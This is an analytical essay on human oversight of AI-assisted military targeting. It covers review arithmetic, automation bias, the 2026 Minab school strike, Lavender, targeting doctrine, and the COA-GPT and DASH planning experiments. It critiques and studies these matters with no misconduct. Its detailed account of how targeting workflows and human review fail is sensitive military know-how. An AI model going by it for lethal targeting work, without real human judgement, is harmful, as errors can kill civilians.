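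Some American thinking favours more fluid arrangements. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that authority should move between people and machines as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. This is sensible in principle, but tempo and uncertainty often conflict. When a battle is both fast and confused, the speed is a reason to automate more, but the confusion is a reason to trust the automation less. The written conditions have to specify which takes priority. For the truck, uncertainty usually should, because the drone can often keep following it.

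### Why missile defence comes out differently

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in about 67 seconds. If tracking takes 20 seconds and the interceptor has to leave 30 seconds before impact, the operator has 17 seconds to decide. Several missiles at once would leave less time for each. A system that waits for approval may fire too late, so a human on the loop makes more sense.

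The other criteria partly support this. Losing the ship is as irreversible as hitting the wrong truck. But the question is easier to answer with a rule written in advance, because radar measures speed, height and direction, and very few civilian objects approach a warship just above the waves at that speed. The open sea is also more likely than a busy road to resemble the test range.

An operator who has 17 seconds to decide whether to press a stop button has little control. People exercise most of their control earlier, when they decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and what counts as a threat. Boardman and McNeish call this prior control, and say it may be the only feasible kind in defence against close-in attack. They add that whoever sets the limits has to think through the legal and moral contingencies beforehand. For example, a captain might require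 approval for each shot once the ship enters a strait under an airline route, and accept a greater risk to the ship.

Boardman and McNeish also list lost communications, too many systems to supervise and too much complexity as reasons for relying on prior control. These reasons need more caution, because a force can create these conditions itself by buying more drones than it can supervise. It can also create its own time pressure. The enemy sets the 67 seconds, but the ninety seconds for the truck may come partly from the force's wish to get through its list. Sometimes the truck really is about to launch, but a launcher raised to fire is also much easier to identify.

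### What the American, British and stricter standards would forbid

The official standards differ less than their wording suggests. The Cove describes the American, British and NATO formulas as siblings, all resting on the same law of war. The differences become clearer with three versions of the truck strike:

- *The quick click*: the commander approves in five seconds after seeing only a label and a score.
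- *The bounded hunt*: the commander sends an armed drone to search ten kilometres of road for an hour and attack any launcher it identifies.
- *The open hunt*: the drone has no limit of area or time, and nobody can recall it.

The American directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that leave the people who command and operate a weapon able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It probably wouldn't forbid the quick click, because it covers weapon systems and the software in this version only makes recommendations. It could permit the bounded hunt if the weapon passed the required reviews. The open hunt would be hard to reconcile with the directive, although E-International Relations noted in 2022 that the Pentagon did not explicitly ban AI from making decisions to use force. The update due this September could change some of these answers.

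Britain's JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight". A wider policy statement, quoted by Boardman and McNeish, opposes systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". That rules out the open hunt. It is unclear whether the same policy allows the quick click, because it treats human judgement over outcomes as essential but sets no minimum for it. The policy could allow the bounded hunt, since people would be involved in designing and testing the drone and in choosing the road.

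Requiring meaningful human control would forbid the most. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British campaign group Article 36 put the idea at the centre of the debate by proposing it as a legal requirement over individual attacks. The quick click fails this requirement because the commander has no basis for judging the particular attack. The bounded hunt also fails if every launcher counts as a separate attack. A looser version, which lets a commander set the limits in advance, might allow an hour-long hunt on an empty desert road but not near a town. A strict version would also be hard to reconcile with the ship's defences, which is one reason supporters need to say whether prior control counts.

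Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. The United States hasn't adopted that standard, though DiNapoli, an American major, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should. Supporters of the standard want more than accuracy. Van Diggelen (2024) cites a list of its purposes that includes dignity and democratic consent. Better software wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a machine shouldn't choose whom to kill.

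The disagreement over the quick click matters most for current practice because the problem can arise with any busy commander, even without an autonomous weapon. Allies also can't assume their own standard applies. The Cove reports that Australian commanders deployed with partners work in practice to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool.

### The NATO group's attempt to make control testable

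All three standards rely on words such as "appropriate" and "meaningful", which an engineer can't test. A NATO research group, HFM-330, spent four years on this problem. Its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), sorts control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and what they control (directly or indirectly). Approving the truck strike is real-time control by one person, while setting limits on a ship's defences is prior control by several.

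The group offers 17 approaches to keeping control, which GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes as covering technical design, measures to maintain situational awareness, and organisational training. An institution would therefore combine several of them, for example an interface that shows the raw video, a limit on where the system may operate, and an exercise in which the system's label is wrong.

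Its bowtie model maps how these measures affect one another at different scales. It links a person and a machine with the organisation around them, society, and still larger systems such as the Earth and space. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), several of whom also belonged to the NATO group, present it in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* as a way to balance local and global perspectives in design. For the truck, someone using the map might ask whether a purchasing decision in the capital has removed the raw video from the analyst's screen, but the map doesn't show which level of automation to choose.

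The group's draft system requirements are more useful for that. Boardman and McNeish set them out under six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. The time requirement, for example, is that a system give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The square brackets mark a placeholder that each project has to replace with a figure and a test.

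For the truck, a project might require that nine out of ten trained commanders can find the evidence against a wrong label within sixty seconds, at night and with two other strikes pending. If they can't, the approval step fails its test, and the project has to change the interface or the time allowed. A project under pressure can fill the brackets with whatever its product already achieves, so someone outside the project should choose the figures before the trials begin.

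### Does reserving the last step protect anyone?

A serious objection to much of this is that people may keep the approval while software effectively makes the decision. It builds on the point in E-International Relations that decisions are the outputs of processes. Wood and colleagues note that the way software frames a choice can undermine careful judgement. The Cove cites the analyst Peter Layton, who argues that AI favours what people can count over what they can't, and easier targets over harder ones. If a list contains only easy targets, a commander who rejects half of them will still be attacking only easy targets.

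The truck shows how one early error spreads. If the identification step mistakes a bread van for a launcher, the no-strike check searches its list for a launcher and finds no match. The harm estimate may assume a military crew, and the planner picks a weapon that can destroy a launcher. The commander then sees four consistent results, although the last three all depend on the first.

Suppose, using invented figures, that software labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers and 50 of the labels are wrong. A commander who catches one error in five lets 40 through, and one who catches two in five lets 30 through. Suppose instead that the commander still catches one in five, but an analyst first checks each vehicle against the raw video and catches seven errors in ten. Then 15 errors reach the commander and 12 get through. The real result would probably be somewhat worse, because the commander will tend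 to miss the same errors as the analyst.

The objection is largely right that reserving only the last step for a person protects little against errors that begin early. But a person's approval at that step is still useful. The commander may know that a ceasefire begins at midnight, which video wouldn't show, and a strike that needs a person's approval can't happen while that person is still asking questions.

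The better response is to keep a person involved in identification as well as approval, and to let that person see the video before the label. The harm estimate should also draw on evidence other than the label, such as a fresh count of the people on the road. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working an eight-hour shift each. Sankar's figure of one person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours doesn't allow for this much work.

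## Making human review catch errors

The time a review needs depends on which errors the reviewer is supposed to find. Ten minutes is probably enough to compare a label with a video, but it may not be enough to discover that a building on an old target list has since become a school. Even with plenty of time, a reviewer can miss an error if every document in the file repeats it.

### What a reviewer needs

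In 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding. A congressional human rights commission opened a hearing on military AI with this story, according to Military Times.

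A reviewer needs time, independent information, the competence to interpret it and the freedom to refuse. Ellison had very little time, but he could see the man's face for himself, was competent to interpret what he saw, and could hold fire without asking anyone. An officer who reviews targets on a screen may have none of these advantages. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

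Information is independent if it would still be right when the machine is wrong. Raw video is independent of the label software puts on it, but a report based on the same database as the label is not. Competence includes knowing how the software tends to fail. A reviewer who can recognise a missile launcher also has to know, for instance, that the model mislabels covered tractors as launchers. Freedom to refuse depends partly on paperwork. An officer who can approve with one click but must justify each refusal to a colonel will probably refuse too rarely.

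Reviewers also need to be alert and to care about the result. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the system was weak and concentrating on borderline cases. A targeting cell could do the same, but it would then spend the least time on targets that look routine, such as an old building with a complete file.

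### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula shows how many mistakes get through:

errors passed = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

*N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers detect before anyone acts. In an illustrative case with 1,000 recommendations, an error rate of 5 percent and a catch rate of 60 percent, 20 errors get through. If faster software doubles the number of recommendations and both rates stay the same, 40 get through.

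Reviewing 1,000 recommended targets at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with ten reviewers has 80 hours per shift, enough to review 240 targets fully or to spend less than five minutes on each of the 1,000. Someone should choose between these options openly, because otherwise the reviewers will rush to get through all the targets.

The catch rate also depends on the error rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a system makes errors in 5 percent of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 60 percent of them, so 20 errors get through. An update then cuts the error rate to 1 percent, but reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of the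 errors, so 8 get through. If the force then moves to an unfamiliar region and the error rate returns to 5 percent, 40 get through, twice as many as before the update.

A high catch rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are doing well, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. A headquarters should also count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject. The first example has 950 correct recommendations, so a reviewer who rejects one in ten of them loses 95 valid targets.

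### What experiments have found

In air defence, people have died both when crews accepted software's errors and when they rejected its correct advice. In 2003, Patriot missile accidents that began partly with errors in an automated decision aid killed three people. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the unjustified rejection of software's advice.

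*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies among 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some read that the adviser was highly competent, and others read that the adviser was less competent.

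People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected the answers. A one-day introduction to AI may therefore leave officers more prone to automation bias than before.

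Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers, 44.6 percent of the 529 invited, and took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. The earlier participants had answered by mid-2023, so some of the difference may come from the cadets' two more years of ordinary experience with chatbots. The researchers say they can't prove that training made the difference. A short survey is also very different from reviewing hundreds of targets during a night shift.

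Research on military personnel is limited. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lushenko, some of it co-written with Sparrow, in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. Officers with that view can still fail to notice when an AI system labels something incorrectly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A targeting screen should therefore make rejecting a recommendation at least as easy as accepting it.

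Language models may make errors harder to notice, because their false answers often look plausible. A false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo reportedly almost led American forces to board the ship. Commenting on the incident, Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, said AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). None of the experiments above tested military staff with language models, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to that setting.

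### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Evidence from outside the Pentagon establishes that it was a school. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that the building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound and that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website.

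The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. An early military review found that American forces were probably responsible, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Counts of the dead at Minab differ, but all include more than 100 children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). A UN mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children, and Military Times reports at least 168.

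The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) relays what unnamed officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They said an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Colleagues reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery.

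That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. MIDB also holds the official no-strike lists, so checking the school against them would probably not have given an independent answer. American doctrine also has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting on the opening day of a campaign, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

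The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which officials said shortened the time for finalising the first day's more than 1,000 targets. Staff had once taken hours to prepare such target lists, and Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. The school was entered in Maven under its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut those teams.

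People disagree about Maven's part in the Minab school strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

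These accounts are mostly compatible. Maven could have worked as designed while staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the target. Researchers call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The aircraft experiments tested the opposite case, in which software gives advice that may be wrong, so they are little help in estimating how often people make the mistake that officials describe at Minab.

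The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials involved in it blame an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than one catastrophic choice. The UN mission concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

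Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also draws on more public information and has strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. The catch rate can't be calculated without knowing how many errors the checks missed. Maven can't correct the official databases, so a wrong entry stays there until a person changes it.

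### Lavender

The Israeli magazine +972 reported that, early in the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, the program that marked people as suspected militants. According to Keating's summary of the report, they did so despite evidence that the program was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 names would include 100 mistakes, and a reviewer who approved every name would catch none of them.

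The Israeli military disputed the report, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the claim in early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. Israel's use of Lavender to search for militants is well established, but the length and quality of the checks remain disputed.

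If Kahn and colleagues are right, better reviewers might not have helped much. When a commander decides that a 90 percent chance of being a militant is enough, a reviewer who follows the rules will approve targets knowing that about one in ten may be a civilian. Only the commander can change that threshold. Independent evidence is also harder to find about a person than about a building. A new satellite image can show a playground, but it can't show whether a man who phones a cousin in an armed group is a member himself.

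### Remedies and what they cost

*Showing the age of the data* is the easiest remedy, but the screen has to show when someone last photographed the site and when someone last confirmed its use. A "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuring for the Minab building, because colleagues had reviewed it several times since 2019. A strict limit on age would take a lot of work. Some American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and updating the critical information on several thousand North Korean targets took more than a year. A warning alone takes less work, but people will soon ignore it if it appears on most targets.

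*Review should require a second independent source.* For a building, this could be a fresh image or a public map. If one check catches 60 percent of errors and an independent check also catches 60 percent, 16 percent get through both. If both checks use the same database, the second may catch no additional errors. Collecting a second source takes time, and an enemy can plant evidence by listing a barracks online as a clinic. A conflict between sources should therefore send the target to an analyst for a closer look rather than settle the matter either way.

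One remedy is to have reviewers write down the latest evidence that a site is military and the best evidence that it isn't. Someone who has to write "last image 2019" may decide to request a newer image. At three minutes each, 1,000 entries take 50 hours. The support for this remedy is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. Reviewers under pressure will also paste in the same sentence each time or have a language model write it, and if forty entries have identical wording, the remedy has stopped working.

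*The force should set a minimum review time.* It can then work out how many targets it can handle. Twenty reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each target can handle 480 in an eight-hour shift. A commander who wants 1,000 has to find more reviewers or start earlier, which is often possible for fixed sites. A minimum time doesn't ensure that reviewers look carefully, though. If most reviews end a few seconds after the minimum, reviewers are probably just waiting for the time to pass. Urgent cases need an exception.

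Supervisors can test reviewers by adding targets they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the catch rate is about 60 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Checking 50 extra targets at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. The planted errors must resemble real ones, so a list of old buildings needs some former barracks that are now schools. They must also stay in a copy of the list that can't reach a weapon, because a planted error that a reviewer misses could otherwise kill someone.

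A headquarters can also estimate the catch rate from real errors by having two people review the same list separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of those errors were found by both. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75 percent. If 30 errors are about 75 percent of the total, that suggests there are 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so about four remain. This works only if the reviewers tend to miss different things. If both rely on the same seven-year-old photograph, they will miss the same errors, and the estimate of how many remain will be far too low.

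Reviewers also need someone who can act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system or the organisation. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 needed a systemic overseer whose job was to catch that remarks in one tool never reached the database.

### People make mistakes too

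The main counter-argument is that Minab was a human failure that more automation could have prevented. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software can compare old and new images of thousands of buildings, a task that bores people, and could have searched those listings in seconds.

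Human control can also make things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a "live red team", an AI that continually looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to a recommended strike.

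The counter-argument is largely right about fixed buildings. It is less convincing as a defence of how forces used AI in February, because they had sped up target production before automating this kind of checking. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm "so they don't get them".

Automated checks may also lead people to check less, but they can still be worth having. Suppose a list of 1,000 items contains 50 errors and reviewers catch half of them, so 25 get through. If an automated check first catches 80 percent of the errors, ten reach the reviewers. Even if the reviewers relax and catch only one in ten, just nine get through. But if all 50 errors are of a kind the check can't detect, such as decoys that look right in every image, they all reach the relaxed reviewers and 45 get through.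 Planted errors should therefore include some that the software is known to miss.

Better detection doesn't always help people identify what they are looking at. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

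Shabibi also examined American operations in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that involved Maven is classified, so his analysis can't establish that it increased the harm either. The Pentagon could largely settle the question by comparing strikes that used the software with similar strikes that didn't, if it investigated what each strike hit.

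## Rewriting doctrine and reorganising staffs

A comparison like that would change how most officers work only once someone wrote its lessons into doctrine. In the United States, the Joint Staff manages the doctrine that all the services share. One office or service drafts a publication, the services and regional commands comment on it, and the Joint Staff settles their disagreements before a senior officer approves the text. Each service also writes its own manuals. Agreement among so many headquarters takes time and is easier to reach when the wording is vague.

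Software changes faster than doctrine. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven, worked with programmers in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The Joint Staff updated its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and then in April 2026, a gap of 19 months, or about six such cycles. Doctrine that specifies which button to press will therefore soon be out of date, but an instruction to look at the video before the label should remain valid through several software updates.

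DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* reports that writers at the Army's doctrine directorate use language models to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, improve grammar and suggest ideas. One writer got three paragraphs from a model and kept one sentence. In another case, a model used in preparing a test on doctrine relied on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the error only because they were an expert. The directorate's head, Richard Creed, says people will review every line a model produces.

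### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The unreleased April edition isn't classified. Bloomberg's journalists read it, and NDTV republished their account. The prediction that people will move from initiating actions to monitoring them appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The edition also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

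With people on the loop, an action goes ahead unless someone stops it. That may be fine for moving a drone to take a second look at a truck, but very dangerous for a strike on the truck. Bloomberg's account doesn't say which actions the drafters have in mind.

The drafters also warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. In an appendix on the history of automation in targeting, they write that automation doesn't replace human thinking, and they keep commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. They say that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but don't supply any, so commanders have no detailed rules for the kind of targeting the drafters predict. The update of the directive on autonomous weapons, which was due in September, may provide the guidelines.

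One suggestion in the text is that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to check whether it is true. The comparison would help if a drone and a satellite had each photographed the same building last week, but not if both platforms' records came from the same old database entry.

When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing current technologies, so the reply doesn't contradict the new chapter, which describes the future. But its accuracy depends on what "select" means. Maven recommended the Minab school as a target and people approved the list, so by the official's definition people selected the school. Neither this statement nor Hegseth's assurance to senators establishes how much anyone examined the recommendation before approving it.

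A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process and drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future threats. The spokesperson also called a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm a key update. It isn't clear whether the drafters used any lessons from the Iran war, which began about two months before the approval. Exercises are safer to learn from than wars, but they include only the problems their designers think of.

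### Turning a warning into a procedure

Units turn doctrine into standing operating procedures, which are local instructions for who does what. Nobody can check whether an officer has obeyed a warning to be cautious, so a unit has to replace it with something more definite. A targeting cell could do this as follows:

1. Name a step and a person, such as the senior imagery analyst, before a building joins the day's list.
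2. Describe an action that others can check. The analyst opens an image less than 30 days old and writes down its date.
3. Decide what happens otherwise. Without a recent image, the building waits.
4. Rehearse the rule with planted errors, on a night when the cell is short of people.
5. Change the rule if the analysts couldn't keep up, and send the results to the doctrine writers.

Some headquarters have built AI into their routines without waiting for new doctrine. Siegel reports in *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI "Data Minutes" for Multi-Domain Missions* that every commander's update at US Army Pacific begins with a "data minute" about uses of AI. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, reviews its AI agents daily and weekly. Its staff decide which tasks an agent may do alone and which a person should still check, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use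 of AI Agents on Its Networks*. If the staff write down why they loosened or tightened each check, doctrine writers can learn from hundreds of small decisions even after the officers who made them have moved to other postings.

### Planning with AI inserted

In the planning procedure, software can now contribute at almost every stage:

- *Mission analysis*: a language model reads the order from above and lists the tasks, limits and gaps. An officer has to compare the list with the order, because one missing "not" can reverse a task.
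- *Courses of action*: the staff enter the forces, the ground and the commander's guidance, and get several plans. Officers should sketch a plan of their own first, or they may only adjust what the machine offers.
- *Wargaming*: software plays each plan many times against a simulated enemy. Someone has to decide how clever that enemy is.
- *Comparison*: software scores the plans. The commander should approve the scoring before seeing which plan wins.
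- *Orders*: a model drafts instructions for each unit, and the units check that they can carry them out.

In *COA-GPT*, an early experiment covering the second and third stages, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave excerpts from military doctrine to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from late 2023. They had it plan an attack by 16 units across a river against 17 enemy units in a version of the computer game StarCraft II. They generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. In some versions, a person corrected the plans, for example by sending both aviation units against the enemy's aviation.

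The US Air Force has run larger experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, six companies and an in-house team build tools alongside the people who would use them. Major General Robert Claude gave The War Zone some results of the second event for its article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Others come from two articles by the organisers, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley, 2025) and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley).

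| | COA-GPT | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Attack across a river in a game | Match weapons to targets | Plan longer operations, such as moving aircraft to new bases |
| Time | Seconds, or a few minutes with corrections | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Under 1 minute, against about 19 |
| Number of plans | Five per version | 10, against 3 | No figure given |
| Quality | Best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert | Accuracy on par with people | 97 percent viable for the best tool, against 48 percent for people |
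| Errors | More friendly losses than the expert or earlier AI methods | Infrared weapons chosen for cloudy weather | Organisers observed no invented facts |

The COA-GPT result is weaker than its 3.4 percent gap suggests. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, and its aviation flew the same patrol each time. The experiment didn't time a human staff writing a plan, so it can't show how much time the software saved. The comparison was also less fair to the software than the gap suggests, because the expert steered the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start. This may explain some of COA-GPT's extra losses.

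The scoring also partly hid friendly losses. The researchers gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost. A tank that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost still adds 10 points, so a plan can score almost as well as the expert's while losing more soldiers. Newer models would probably write better plans, but this flaw in the scoring would remain.

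Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, thinks this reliance on numbers is an old problem. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. The count also couldn't measure how determined the other side was. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, accepts that force ratios and casualty estimates are useful, but thinks they leave out morale, surprise and the enemy's reaction. A staff can partly correct for this by having an experienced officer play the enemy against the plan the software ranks highest.

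The eight seconds reported for DASH 2 is the time an algorithm took to produce options. The event compared human teams with teams of people and machines, so it would be more useful to know how long the mixed teams took to reach a decision. The organisers also give different figures for the number of options. Claude spoke of ten against three, while Henley reports that machines produced 30 times as many as people.

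More options also take longer to check. According to the U.S. Air Force, two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though the organisers said a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them. In practice she would look at the first few on the list, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of plans.

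The 97 percent in DASH 3 is impressive, but it compares the best tool with people in general, who scored 48 percent. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with people in general, or the best tool with the best crew. Henley doesn't say how many plans the organisers assessed, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. People also added the weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the result doesn't show that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as 80 percent solutions, and it seems sensible to use them that way.

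In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool: one identified objects, the next matched forces to them and the last wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team completed five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. The organisers were still analysing the data. Chaining tools can also compound their errors, which the captain's figure doesn't measure. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time. A later event put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and measured workload, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no performance figures.

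Scale AI sells this technology, yet its paper *Agentic Warfare* concedes that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning. It proposes that the Joint Staff set a common framework for comparing tools on the quality of plans, the risks that staff identify and performance under pressure, as well as speed. This is a good idea, provided that someone other than the suppliers writes the test scenarios.

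### The targeting cell of twenty

The most influential claim about smaller staffs is that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the 2003 targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reported the comparison in 2024. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She was studying how the corps developed the software, not how well it worked. She gives no figures for targets, hours or mistakes alongside the comparison.

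The two numbers also cover different groups, since the 20 people all sat in the cell, while the 2,000 included people who supported one. The new cell had outside support too. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on the software, and other people operated the satellites that supplied the images. Some of the labour has probably disappeared, but people not counted as staff now do some of it. The 2003 cell also faced a real enemy, while the corps practised in simulations and live-fire exercises.

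These qualifications tend to be left out. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes a Palantir architect who had seen "stats" in which 20 people did the work of 2,000 intelligence officers. Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

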